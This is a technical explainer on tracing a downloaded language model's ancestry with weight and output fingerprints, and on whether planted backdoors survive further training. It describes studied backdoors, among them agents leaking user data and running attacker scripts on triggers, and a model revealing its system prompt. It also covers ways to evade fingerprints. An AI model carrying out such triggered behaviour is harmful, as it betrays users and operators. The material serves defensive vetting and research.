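The right cutoff also depends on what the team will do with a match. For an allowlist of known-good models, the dangerous error is a false match, because the team would trust a stranger's model based on its examination of a different one. A missed match only means somebody has to review a harmless file. The team should therefore set a high cutoff and accept that some true descendants will fall below it.

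A missed match is the dangerous error for a blocklist of known-bad models, because it could let a descendant of a backdoored model run on the laptop. ModelDNA's cutoff of 0.90 is designed to prevent false accusations, so it is too strict for a blocklist. A blocklist search should also send the tool's unresolved results to an analyst.

A lower cutoff produces more false alarms, which can outnumber the real ones. Suppose a company checks 1,000 models against its blocklist, and one of them descends from a known-bad model. If 2.8% of the harmless models trigger a false match, the analyst will receive about 28 false alarms along with the one real case. The company should therefore hold a matched file for closer comparison, preferably of the weight differences, before anyone reports the uploader as an attacker.

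## When weights do not line up or cannot be read

Weight comparison works best when a model has one parent of the same shape and the team can read the weights of both. The employee's file should meet these conditions if its name is accurate, but some other downloads won't. Someone may have merged several models, cut layers out of one, or shipped a model inside an encrypted app.

### Working out what went into a merge

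A merged model resembles all its parents, so a search can return several good matches without showing how much each contributed. Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA can estimate the proportions, because nearly every popular merging method produces roughly a weighted sum.

A plain average is already a weighted sum. A method called task arithmetic starts from the shared base model B and adds a scaled weight difference from each parent:

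W = B + λ₁(W₁ − B) + λ₂(W₂ − B)

Collecting the terms gives (1 − λ₁ − λ₂)B + λ₁W₁ + λ₂W₂. This is also a weighted sum whose coefficients add up to one, with the base as an extra parent. Slerp, another common method, moves from one parent to the other along an arc, which is almost straight because the parents are fine-tunes of one base with cosines of 0.99 or more. TIES and DARE discard some of each parent's changes, so individual weights deviate from the sum, but the deviations largely average out over many weights.

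Because modelDNA samples every model at the same positions, the samples follow the same sum as the full weights. If y is the merged model's sample and x₀ to x_k are those of the candidate parents, then:

y ≈ α₀x₀ + α₁x₁ + … + α_k x_k

Ordinary regression can't find the α values reliably. The candidates are so alike that replacing some of one with some of another hardly changes the sum, and a little noise can produce wildly wrong proportions. Bin Adil and Aamir solve this by requiring the α values to add up to one. Then α₀ equals 1 − (α₁ + … + α_k), and substituting this into the sum gives:

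y − x₀ ≈ α₁(x₁ − x₀) + … + α_k(x_k − x₀)

If x₀ is the shared base, each bracket is the difference between a parent's weights and the base's. Differences from separate training runs are nearly perpendicular, so the regression can estimate each coefficient almost independently of the others.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested modelDNA on Monarch-7B, whose developer had published its recipe of three related fine-tunes in proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. Using only fingerprints, modelDNA estimated the proportions at 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It gave the base model a coefficient of −0.01, close to the correct value of zero.

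Even so, the tool labelled the result "ambiguous", not a merge. It tests for a merge by measuring how much of the error left by the best single parent disappears when it fits a mixture of parents. The figure is near 100% for an exact merge and about 40% for a merge that was later fine-tuned. It is about 25% for a model that is only a sibling of one candidate, because adding a second parent always improves the fit a little by chance. The tool therefore requires at least 30%, and Monarch reached only 21.9%. Monarch's developer had used a version of DARE, which randomly discarded part of each parent's changes and left errors about as large as the changes.

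The tool also warned that two of the parents had nearly identical weight differences, with a correlation of 0.987. When the differences are this similar, it can't reliably estimate how much each parent contributed, although its estimates for Monarch happened to be right.

Like modelDNA's 0.90 cutoff, the 30% requirement is too strict for a blocklist. A coefficient of 0.3 on a known-bad parent is enough reason to hold the file, even if the tool does not certify a merge. The warning about similar parents matters more, because if one of two near-identical fine-tunes contains a backdoor, the tool may attribute the backdoored model's share of the merge to the harmless one.

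The results also depend on the list of candidates, which the user must supply. AlphaMonarch-7B is a fine-tune of Monarch-7B, and the tool gave Monarch a coefficient of 1.000 when it was on the list. When the list included only more distant ancestors, the tool gave one grandparent 0.44. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that this number reflected shared ancestry, not a recipe.

Merges in 4-bit files are harder to certify. If rounding adds an error of 6% and each parent differs from the base by 2%, even the correct mixture would remove only a few percent of the remaining error. The estimated proportions could still be useful, because rounding errors are mostly unrelated to any parent's changes and the tool averages over about half a million weights of each type.

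### Pruned and reshaped models

Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B and training the result further. The smaller model has 28 layers instead of 32, and its matrices have different dimensions, so their weights cannot be compared position by position. Zhu and colleagues designed a test for such cases that compares how the models' internal units respond to the same text.

The test uses the feed-forward blocks. In Llama and most other current models, each hidden unit in a block computes two numbers from its input, a "gate" value and an "up" value. It passes the gate value through a fixed function and multiplies the result by the up value. The test works as follows:

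1. Run the same passages through both models and record every unit's gate and up values.
2. Using only the gate values, pair each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other.
3. Pair the units again, using only the up values.
4. Measure how well the two sets of pairs agree.

If the smaller model inherited its units from the larger one, both pairings should match each inherited unit to the same unit in the larger model. If the models are independent, the pairings should agree only by chance. Reordering the units doesn't affect the result because each unit's gate and up values move together. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that nobody can separate these values without changing the model's output, but they haven't proved it.

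One study traced Llama 3.2 3B by comparing each of its 28 layers with each of the 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and counting a p-value below 0.0001 as a match. Chance alone should produce about 0.09 matches in 896 comparisons, so even one would be notable. The matches indicated which of the original layers Meta had kept. The pairings also suggested which units had survived when Meta cut the width of each block from 14,336 to 8,192. Meta apparently took them from across the whole block, not just from the first 8,192.

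The test can also find a shared part in models that otherwise differ. StripedHyena-Nous-7B has a different architecture from Mistral 7B but includes some of its layers, and a related test based on the weights found that they probably shared an embedding table and some attention matrices. Zhu and colleagues also replaced the feed-forward blocks of Vicuna, a fine-tune of Llama 2, one at a time with blocks twice as wide that they had trained from scratch to imitate the originals. The test still detected the link to Llama 2 in every case.

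Unlike the exact test for models of the same shape, this one has no mathematical guarantee on its false-match rate. In practice its results behaved like p-values, spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 for 141 independent pairs. For every related pair, they were too small for the software to represent. For the two independently trained OLMo models, the results at four points in training were 0.809, 0.443, 0.343 and 0.027. A value as low as 0.027 isn't surprising among so many tests, but a team using the common cutoff of 0.05 would have reported a false match. Real relatives score so far below 0.05 that the team can use a much stricter cutoff and still detect them.

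Like the exact test, this one does not show which model came first. *Witness Overlap* (2026) treats that as a separate problem. It assumes that an earlier test has identified the family, then tries to work out which member is the parent.

### Six fingerprints compared

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six fingerprints on models from seven families, including fine-tuned, merged, quantized and distilled versions. Two fingerprints use only the weights. The other four require running the model and recording its internal representations, the numbers that carry information about the text from one layer to the next.

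Tang and colleagues counted any similarity of at least 0.5 as a match:

| Fingerprint | What it compares | Related pairs found | Unrelated pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights, by direct cosine | 91.7% | 100% |
| ICS | Products of weight matrices that reordering doesn't change | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | Representations at one layer | 100% | 0% |
| CREF | Responses to selected concepts | 100% | 2.1% |
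| AttnDiff | Changes in attention between paired prompts | 100% | 28.6% |
| TrFP | How much each layer changes the representation | 100% | 100% |

Weight fingerprints missed some related models but matched no unrelated ones. Three of the fingerprints based on running the model matched every related model, but also most or all of the unrelated ones.

Part of the problem is CKA, the similarity measure these three use. With 200 test texts and 8,192 dimensions, two sets of random numbers scored 0.976 on it. A corrected version reduced this to 0.001, but seven separately trained models still scored between 0.61 and 0.80 against one another. The same architectures with random weights mostly scored much lower, averaging 0.46, so training seems to make unrelated models represent text in similar ways. Even on the corrected measure, Qwen3-1.7B was slightly closer to Qwen2.5-7B, which Tang and colleagues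 count as unrelated, than to its own instruction-tuned version.

Some weight fingerprints give low similarity scores for a pruned model and its parent. For Llama 2 and its pruned descendant Sheared-Llama 1.3B, direct cosine similarity was 0.02 and ICS was 0.29. TrFP, which Tang and colleagues developed, gave 0.89. AttnDiff gave 0.99, but it averages 0.75 for unrelated models, so its higher score does not show that it identifies descendants better.

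Tang and colleagues also tested three models in GPTQ, the 4-bit format that modelDNA can't unpack. Direct cosine couldn't compare them either. ICS scored at least 0.98 for two of them but only 0.007 for the third, a quantized OLMo 2, so an ordinary change of format can hide a related model from ICS. TrFP scored between 0.83 and 0.92 on all three.

The table's cutoff of 0.5 is somewhat unfair to the methods with false matches, because it suits TrFP much better than AttnDiff. Related models averaged 0.988 on AttnDiff, so a higher cutoff might have separated many of the pairs. TrFP's perfect score is also less impressive than its 672 unrelated pairs suggest, since they all come from seven families. For a pruned model or one in an unreadable format, it makes sense to use a fingerprinting method that runs the model, but only with a cutoff based on scores for unrelated models. The team should also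 inspect the rest of the package first, then run the model on an isolated machine.

### What "no match" can mean

Published attacks have defeated fingerprints that researchers once considered robust. A search for a model's parent can also fail for innocent reasons. The parent may be missing from the reference set, the model's developer may have added or removed layers, or the tool may be unable to read the format.

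Finding no match in a blocklist search is useful evidence against accidental reuse of a bad model, but weak evidence against a deliberate attack, because an attacker may have prepared the file to hide its parent. Suppose the team thinks there is a 1% chance that a file descends from a known-bad model in its reference set. If the search detects 90% of such descendants and rarely matches other models, finding no match lowers the chance to about 0.1%. But if an attacker has prepared the file to defeat the search and always succeeds, the chance stays at 1%.

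Hiding a model's parent doesn't help an attacker get past an allowlist, because an unmatched file remains unapproved. An attacker is more likely to want a false claim about the parent to be accepted. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers this danger separately from hidden parents, and describes someone presenting a close relative, such as a grandparent, as a model's direct parent. The employee's uploader could similarly name Meta's release and leave out a malicious fine-tune in between, and the weights would still match Meta's.

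A "no match" result is most informative when the uploader has named a parent. An ordinary fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B should match it closely, even when quantized to 4 bits. If the employee's file doesn't match, and the team has confirmed that its tool can read the format and that it has the right version of Llama, the description is probably false. The team can then reject the file without knowing where the weights came from.

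Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports when direct similarity is low but the singular values, which reordering doesn't change, are still similar. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't rearrange a model's units, so this pattern suggests that somebody rearranged them on purpose. The team should first check whether file conversion caused it, because the software that creates GGUF files also rearranges some rows. If conversion doesn't explain the pattern, the team has a reason to hold the file.

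Defenders can make evasion harder by keeping some of the test texts private. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned two models to lower their TrFP similarity to the originals. The similarity fell sharply on the texts used in the attack, but stayed above 0.5 on a separate set the attacker hadn't seen.

### Why distillation leaves no trace in the weights

A distilled student that starts from random weights does not inherit its teacher's weights. It is trained to match the teacher's outputs, which don't determine which of its units do which part of the computation. The two models therefore have no shared arrangement of units for a larger sample or a better similarity measure to detect.

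Many students start from another trained model instead. Weight comparison can identify that model, but not the teacher. If the employee's file is a Llama fine-tune trained on another chatbot's business letters, the search will find Llama 3.1 8B but not the chatbot. This matters for security because specially constructed backdoors can pass from teacher to student, according to research that Chang and colleagues cite.

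A student model's outputs may carry traces of its teacher. But similar outputs can also come from shared training data, as *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) found in a comparison of 32 models. It gave each model 250 fixed prompts and used a layer near the output to record the 20 tokens the model ranked as most likely to come next. The score for two models was the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one, averaged over the prompts.

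Models with no documented relationship averaged 0.22, and fine-tunes averaged 0.39 against their base models. Three Pythia models that shared training data but no weights had the highest average, 0.48. The fine-tune and Pythia averages each rest on only three pairs, but models from other organisations trained on the same data also scored well above unrelated ones. If two models have similar outputs but unrelated weights, the team should consider whether they share a teacher or training data, though the outputs alone won't show which.

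### Testing a model from its outputs

Sometimes the team has only a model's outputs. A phone app may contain a model that is encrypted or compiled for a particular chip, and a remote service does not expose its weights. The team can still send prompts to the model and compare its answers with those of known models.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. They used short random prompts without an obvious continuation, since nearly every model would complete "To be or not to" in the same way. For each prompt they recorded the single most likely next token from the suspect model, the possible parent and a set of control models that weren't its ancestors. The similarity of two models is the share of prompts on which they choose the same token:

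μ = (number of matching tokens) / T, where T is the number of prompts

The next step is to check whether the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with every control. Suppose it agrees with the parent on 50% of prompts and with the closest control on 45%. With 500 prompts, the standard test for comparing two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.06, which is inconclusive. With 3,000 prompts, it gives about 0.00005. Nikolić and colleagues also tighten the significance threshold to allow for the number of controls.

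They tested the method on two collections totaling over 600 models, each with 30 million to 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the links it reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of the real links. It made almost no false reports when the testers named the suspected parent in advance, as the employee's uploader has done.

In the larger collection, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised the share of real links found from 56% to 77% but lowered the share of reports that were correct from 95% to 92%. With enough prompts, the test can detect small but real similarities that come from shared training data or a shared specialty rather than descent, so the p-value doesn't measure the chance of a wrong conclusion about ancestry.

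The choice of controls matters even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of the links the test reported in the larger collection were correct. Two medical models will look unusually close if all the controls are general chatbots. A negative result means only that the test couldn't establish a link. Nikolić and colleagues also didn't try to handle developers who deliberately alter their models' outputs.

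A tester can learn more from a service that returns probabilities as well as text. Kim and Lee studied 182 model variants in six families in *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Their method uses the likelihoods that models assign to text sequences, so the service must return one log-probability for each token. The tester doesn't need to choose the prompts.

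The method separated descendants from similar models in the same family with an AUROC of 0.85 to 1.00. This is the probability that a randomly chosen descendant scores higher than a randomly chosen non-descendant, and guessing would give 0.5. The method couldn't identify which derivative a service was running or reconstruct a family tree. It failed when the system instructions were hostile or the service returned no probabilities. Kim and Lee recommend using it to decide which models to examine further, not as proof.

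*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* tries to recover the lineage tree from token probabilities, but it assumes that the tester knows which tasks the models were fine-tuned for and has test examples for each one. A team with a model file from a stranger will rarely know those tasks.

Wu and colleagues had similar trouble naming the exact parent. For five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, their method ranked the true base model first once and second four times among 33 candidates. In those four cases, a close relative ranked first, such as an instruction-tuned version of the same base.

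One response is to report several candidates instead of one. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* repeatedly tests a list of possible ancestors and removes those it can rule out. The remaining set should contain every true ancestor on the list with a chosen probability, such as 95%. This suits a blocklist, since the team can hold any model whose set includes a known-bad model. As with merges, the method can't name an ancestor that isn't on the list.

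A close match in outputs is also poor evidence that nobody has added a backdoor, because the test prompts are unlikely to include the trigger. *Trust from afar* describes experiments in which a backdoored variant of GPT-2 passed every ordinary kind of test query. The operator of a remote service could also replace the model after the test.

### The Nemotron and Qwen study

Weight and output fingerprints have different weaknesses, so agreement between them should be stronger evidence than either alone. Chang and colleagues, from Cisco and the model-fingerprinting company VAIL, tested how well the two agree on NVIDIA's Nemotron models, whose starting weights NVIDIA has documented.

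The Cisco half of the study is the count of Qwen models among each Nemotron model's 15 nearest neighbours by weights. VAIL's method ran 1,159 models on fixed input and summarised how each one turned that input into scores for the next token. The researchers then made the same count among the 100 nearest neighbours in VAIL's catalogue:

| Starting weights | Qwen share of neighbours, Cisco | Qwen share of neighbours, VAIL |
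|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| *Qwen share of whole catalogue* | *12.0%* | *14.9%* |

Enrichment is the neighbours' share divided by the catalogue's share. For the Nemotron models built on Qwen, it was 20.9/12.0 = 1.74 with Cisco's method (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.02) and 28.1/14.9 = 1.89 with VAIL's (1.53 to 2.24). Both intervals are above 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either result. Google's and Meta's models, which have no documented Qwen weights, showed no such enrichment with either method.

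Both methods also put the three groups in the order the documentation predicts. An ordering this strong almost never appeared in 100,000 random reassignments of the models to groups. The study is good evidence that ancestry remains detectable after a company retrains a model and releases it under its own name.

Agreement between the two methods doesn't prove that a particular model descends from Qwen. If each method had a 1% false-match rate and their errors were independent, both would falsely match the same unrelated pair only 0.01% of the time. But a shared architecture, a common teacher or overlapping training data can cause both methods to make the same false match. In the worst case, all their false matches would coincide, and the joint rate would still be 1%.

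NVIDIA's own models may be an example of this influence. They had more Qwen neighbours than expected with VAIL's method but not with Cisco's. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which could make its models behave like Qwen without sharing any weights. Chang and colleagues suggest this explanation but can't rule out chance or differences between the catalogues.

Individual models also varied widely around these averages. With Cisco's method, the Qwen share ranged from 7% to 33% both among Nemotron models built on Qwen and among those built on NVIDIA's own weights. With VAIL's method, at least one model built on Qwen had no Qwen models among its 100 nearest neighbours. A team looking at one Nemotron model couldn't tell from its neighbours whether it was built on Qwen or on NVIDIA's own weights, and would need NVIDIA's documentation or a direct comparison with the suspected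 parent's weights.

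## What a known-bad parent predicts

If the team finds that the employee's file descends from a known-bad model, the danger depends on *s*, the probability that a parent's harmful behaviour survives in its derivative. In experiments, some backdoors have survived later training almost unchanged, while others have disappeared completely.

Kurita, Michel and Neubig showed in 2020 that a backdoor planted in a pretrained language model can survive fine-tuning for a new task. Hubinger and colleagues found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that some backdoors also survive safety training (recounted in Huang, Puri and colleagues, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, 2026).

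Newer experiments mostly follow the same plan. Researchers plant a backdoor, check that it works, train the model further on harmless data, and measure the backdoor's success rate again. The success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the harmful behaviour. The later training stands in for the work of a developer who doesn't know about the backdoor.

### Backdoors that survived

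*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the highest survival rates. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 agents to send private user data to an outside server whenever a trigger appeared, then fine-tuned them on harmless examples. In customer-service agents, the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning on 1,000 to 5,000 new examples. In web-browsing agents, it still worked 100% of the time after fine-tuning on the original training data with every malicious example removed. The agents also got better at their legitimate tasks at first, so a developer who tracked only performance would have seen nothing wrong.

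Reinforcement learning did not remove the backdoor either. Boisvert and colleagues trained a backdoored agent for three rounds on 200 harmless tasks, rewarding it for completing them. Its task success rose from 35% to 45%, while the backdoor's success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared during this training, so the agent was never penalized for responding to it. Even if the trigger had appeared, an agent that leaked data and still finished the task would have received the full reward.

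*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that controls a robot. The model's backdoor worked 86.4% of the time at first, 77.4% after 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, and 73.4% after 5,000. But success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2%, so part of the decline probably came from the robot getting worse at tasks in general.

A backdoor can also enter a model family during pretraining. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained three small Qwen3 models from scratch on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. The backdoor was meant to make a model download and run an attacker's script when it saw a file path containing the word "anthropic". Given 32 tries at each prompt, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, produced the harmful command at least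 once for 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers), and for 92.7% after preference training and reinforcement learning. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols instead, the figures were 13.1% and 10.5%.

These backdoors rarely worked right after pretraining because the models hadn't learned the chat format the agents would use. They began to work once harmless fine-tuning taught the models that format. A derivative can therefore look more dangerous in tests than its parent, and an analyst who tested only the base model might wrongly conclude that its backdoor hardly mattered.

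### Backdoors that faded or disappeared

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that training on harmless coding tasks greatly weakened a backdoor in coding agents. A short comment in a piece of code triggered the backdoor, which made the agent upload the file where programmers often keep passwords and keys. At first, the backdoor worked every time in all three Qwen models, which had 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. After 3,000 updates on these tasks, it worked 8%, 20% and 7% of the time. Reinforcement learning then changed these rates by no more than one percentage point.

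Smaller models sometimes lost their backdoors entirely. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in models that classified film reviews as positive or negative, so that a few rare tokens made a model answer "sorry, I cannot answer that." After further training on clean reviews, the backdoor's success rate fell from 46% to zero in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights and from 87% to 4% in a Llama model with 1 billion. In the smallest Qwen model, it fell only from 100% to 70%.

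Training on an unrelated task can leave a backdoor partly working. In *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026), the trigger was the length of the input. Once a message passed about 64 tokens, the model revealed its system prompt, the hidden instructions a company gives it. The backdoor worked every time on messages a few tokens over that length. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic, which cut the backdoor's success rate to about 40%. The model sorted articles almost as accurately as one fine-tuned from a clean base (91.55% against 91.68%), so its accuracy on the new task did not reveal the backdoor.

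Huang and colleagues tried to erase backdoors on purpose. A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't train the model to ignore it, so the researchers planted a second backdoor with a trigger they chose, then trained the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this would also remove the original backdoor. The original triggers included a user located in Reykjavik and a request written in French. The harmful actions included deleting a folder and transferring money.

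Planting the second backdoor succeeded in 100 of 115 attempts on Qwen3-8B. In those 100 cases, the original backdoor had the following fate:

- 56 were erased, with a success rate of 5% or less
- 19 were rerouted, so the model still recognised the old trigger but no longer carried out the old action
- 10 survived partially
- 15 persisted

In 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, the old trigger set off the second backdoor's action at least half the time. An analyst who checked only for the original action would have missed this.

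Training the model to ignore the second trigger then removed most of what was left. When the model learned to carry on with the user's task, the original backdoor ended up below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When it learned to mention the trigger and refuse, this happened in 14 of 18. However, many of the original backdoors were already weak, so the method may work less well against strong ones. Attackers can also plant several backdoors at once. In models with two to four backdoors, planting another erased only 36% of the originals.

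Distillation can remove ordinary backdoors more thoroughly. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) reports image-classifier backdoors that worked nearly every time in the teacher but almost never in students distilled on clean images. Clean images barely activated the parts of the teacher that handled the trigger, so the students had little of that behaviour to imitate. The paper also presents a backdoor designed to survive distillation. Mansurov and colleagues found that students matching a teacher's probabilities could pick up a trigger from ordinary prompts. Distillation therefore lowers the risk from a bad parent without removing it.

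### Why the results disagree

The main results for language models differ widely, even among backdoors that worked almost perfectly at the start:

| Experiment | Model | Later training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boisvert and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, 3B and 7B | Harmless agent tasks | Near 100% | Over 90% |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, 7B | Reinforcement learning | 99.7% | 99.6% |
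| Cui and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, 0.5B and 1.5B | Clean film reviews | 100%, 46% | 70%, 0% |
| Cui and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1B | Clean film reviews | 87% | 4% |
| Wen and colleagues | Open-weight chat model | Sorting news articles | Up to 100% | About 40% |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen3, 8B | A second, defensive backdoor | Near 100% | 5% or less in 56 of 100 cases |
| Zhan and colleagues | Qwen coding models, 3B, 7B and 30B | Harmless coding tasks | 100% | 8%, 20%, 7% |
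| Zhan and colleagues | The same three | Reinforcement learning | 8%, 20%, 7% | 7%, 20%, 8% |

One reason for the disagreement is that backdoors differ in strength. Success rates hide this difference, because a model can score 100% whether it makes the harmful action slightly or much more likely than the alternatives. Zhan and colleagues measured strength by the probability a model gave to the harmful action when the trigger was present. They compared variants of one backdoored model, holding other conditions roughly constant. After the same harmless training, the success rate was 23% for the weakest variants and up to 95% for the strongest.

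Huang and colleagues found a similar hidden difference. They took five backdoors that had survived later training and planted them again, using training examples written by a different AI model. Both versions worked 100% of the time at first, but four of the five new ones disappeared under the same later training. Five cases are too few to generalise from, but they are a reason not to predict survival from the parent's success rate alone.

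Another reason is how the new training interacts with the old. Zhan and colleagues describe the effect of one small step of harmless training as follows:

L(after) ≈ L(before) − η (b · g)

L is the backdoor's loss, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the harmful action, and η is the step size. The vectors b and g are the gradients of the backdoor's loss and the harmless training's loss, and each points in the direction that increases its loss fastest. If b · g is negative, a step of harmless training raises L and weakens the backdoor. If b · g is positive, the step lowers both losses, and an innocent developer unknowingly strengthens the backdoor.

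The measured interaction was negative for the ordinary backdoors in all three coding models, which fits the steep fall in their success rates. The 7-billion-weight model had the strongest backdoor and the least negative interaction, and it kept the highest success rate. However, the formula describes only one update, and the gradients change as training goes on, so it can't predict the outcome of thousands of updates.

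Later training on data similar to the attacker's doesn't always have the same effect on a backdoor. Clean film reviews erased most of the ordinary backdoor in two of Cui and colleagues' models, while cleaned web-browsing data left Boisvert and colleagues' backdoor intact. In an earlier version of Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the attacker's and developer's data came from overlapping tasks. The backdoor kept a success rate of 40% in the 7-billion-weight model and 49% in the 3-billion-weight model, compared with 20% and 8% when the tasks were separate. Training that preserves a model's old skills can also preserve a backdoor. When Cui and colleagues trained a model with a particularly durable backdoor on mathematics and programming, the backdoor's success rate fell to 67%. It stayed at 100% when they mixed in clean film reviews to preserve the model's original skill.

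The amount of later training also matters, but repeating the same data may do little to remove a backdoor. Zhan and colleagues gave their 7-billion-weight model another 3,100 updates on data it had already seen, and the backdoor's success rate fell only from 20% to 17%. About 3,100 updates on unused data then cut it to 2%. The unused examples were failed attempts at coding tasks, while the earlier ones were successful, so the novelty of the data may not fully explain the drop.

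The model's architecture can also affect how well a backdoor survives fine-tuning. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes three image classifiers that received the same clean fine-tuning on about 500 pictures. The backdoor's success rate fell from 93.5% to 40.3% in one and stayed above 99% in the other two. In language models, size doesn't reliably predict whether a backdoor survives. Survival rose with size in Hu and colleagues' experiment, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%, but showed no steady trend in Zhan and colleagues' three models.

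Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers count. Hu and colleagues gave each prompt 32 tries, whereas Zhan and colleagues gave each input one. If a backdoor has a 7% chance of working on each try and the tries are independent, the chance that it works at least once in 32 is:

1 − 0.93³² ≈ 0.90

Success rates of 7% and 90% could therefore describe the same backdoor. The higher figure is more relevant to an agent that encounters the trigger many times.

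For the same reason, the team shouldn't use a success rate directly as *s*. The backdoor still worked in all three of Zhan and colleagues' fine-tuned models, though only 7% to 20% of the time. If *s* means the chance that any harmful behaviour remains, it was 100% in that experiment.

Averages over these experiments may also understate the risk from a determined attacker. Backdoors designed to last kept success rates of 99% to 100% in Cui and colleagues' main tests and 21% to 74% after supervised fine-tuning in Zhan and colleagues' models.

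### Weaknesses that nobody planted

Derivatives can also inherit accidental flaws. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) used an automated method to find jailbreaks for several publicly released models, then tried them on five fine-tunes of each. Jailbreaks found on a fine-tune's parent worked significantly better than those found on unrelated models.

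Tan and colleagues also found that they could partly predict from the parent's internal representations alone which jailbreaks would carry over. Fine-tuning usually leaves much of that internal structure in place, so a prompt that exploits it in the parent has a good chance of working in the child. An attacker can prepare the prompt on a public copy of Llama and use it against a company's private fine-tune without any earlier access to that fine-tune.

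This kind of inheritance is a poor reason to block a model, because every widely used parent, including those the team has approved, probably has some jailbreaks. Lineage is more useful for deciding what to test. If somebody publishes a new jailbreak for Llama 3.1 8B, the team should try it on every Llama 3.1 8B derivative the company runs.

Traits can also pass between models through training data that seems unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) named this effect subliminal learning. In their experiments, a teacher model with a particular preference wrote lists of numbers, and a student model fine-tuned on those numbers acquired the preference, even after the researchers had filtered the data. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student shared a base model, probably because models with the same base keep the same arrangement of units, so small patterns in the teacher's output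 move the student's weights toward the teacher's.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the basic effect but found that its strength varied by model. Qwen showed a much larger effect than Gemma, and Ministral showed almost none. The trait may also change during transfer. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which tested favourite colours, a teacher's preference for one colour sometimes raised the student's preference for a similar colour more than for the original.

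A student can pick up a teacher's hidden preference without reading anything the teacher wrote. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes students that trained only on their own answers and a judge model's scores, yet acquired the judge's preference. The researchers detected no transfer when the judge had the same preference but came from a different base model than the students, which supports Cloud and colleagues' finding about shared bases.

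This means a harmful model could influence another without being its parent. If someone fine-tuned Meta's clean Llama release on text written by a malicious Llama derivative, a weight comparison might find only Meta's release. The replications tested preferences for animals, actors, colours and the like, which are very different from a working backdoor. The security team therefore has reason to ask who or what wrote a model's training data, but not to distrust every model that shares a base with a bad one.

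### What a match justifies

A confirmed match with a known-bad parent is reason enough to keep the file off the employee's laptop. The employee can find another writing assistant, and the team can block the file without proving that the backdoor survived. The case for blocking is stronger if the file is only a quantized copy of the bad parent, because there has been no further training that might have erased the backdoor.

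The match doesn't establish that this file is malicious. Later training may have removed the backdoor, or the known-bad model may be a sibling rather than a parent. The uploader may also have fine-tuned a bad parent in good faith. The team should record the file as a descendant of a known-bad model, and call a file "malicious" only if somebody has found harmful behaviour in it.

Whoever exposed the parent may already have published its trigger, so if the team wants to investigate, it can start by testing that. A handful of tests won't be enough, because a backdoor that works 7% of the time has about a 23% chance of never working in 20 independent tests. It would almost certainly show up in 100 tests, but a backdoor that works 2% of the time would still have about a 13% chance of going undetected.

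The team should also test the trigger at different points in the model's work. After supervised fine-tuning, Zhan and colleagues' smallest model responded to 8 of 100 triggers placed at random points, but to none of 100 placed at the first available point. The team should use the same chat format the employee would use and look for any unexpected action, since later training may have attached the old trigger to a new action. If the trigger produces harmful behaviour, the team can call this copy malicious. If nothing happens, the risk is lower, but the file may still contain the backdoor.

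Training the file further would be a poor way to make it safe. Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-weight model still responded to 2% of triggers after a total of roughly 9,000 harmless updates. If the company needs a model for business writing, it would do better to fine-tune Meta's original release.

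## What a known-good parent leaves open

Even if the employee's file matches Llama 3.1 8B, which the team has approved, an attacker could have started from the same release and trained something harmful into it.

### How small a malicious change can be

Fine-tuning can add a backdoor while barely changing the weights. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained small models to answer questions about capital cities. An eighth of the examples contained a trigger phrase, which taught the models to agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. A clean fine-tune changed the weights by only 0.06% to 0.11% of their norm. Khilar trained the backdoored models with the same settings, so their changes should be about as small.

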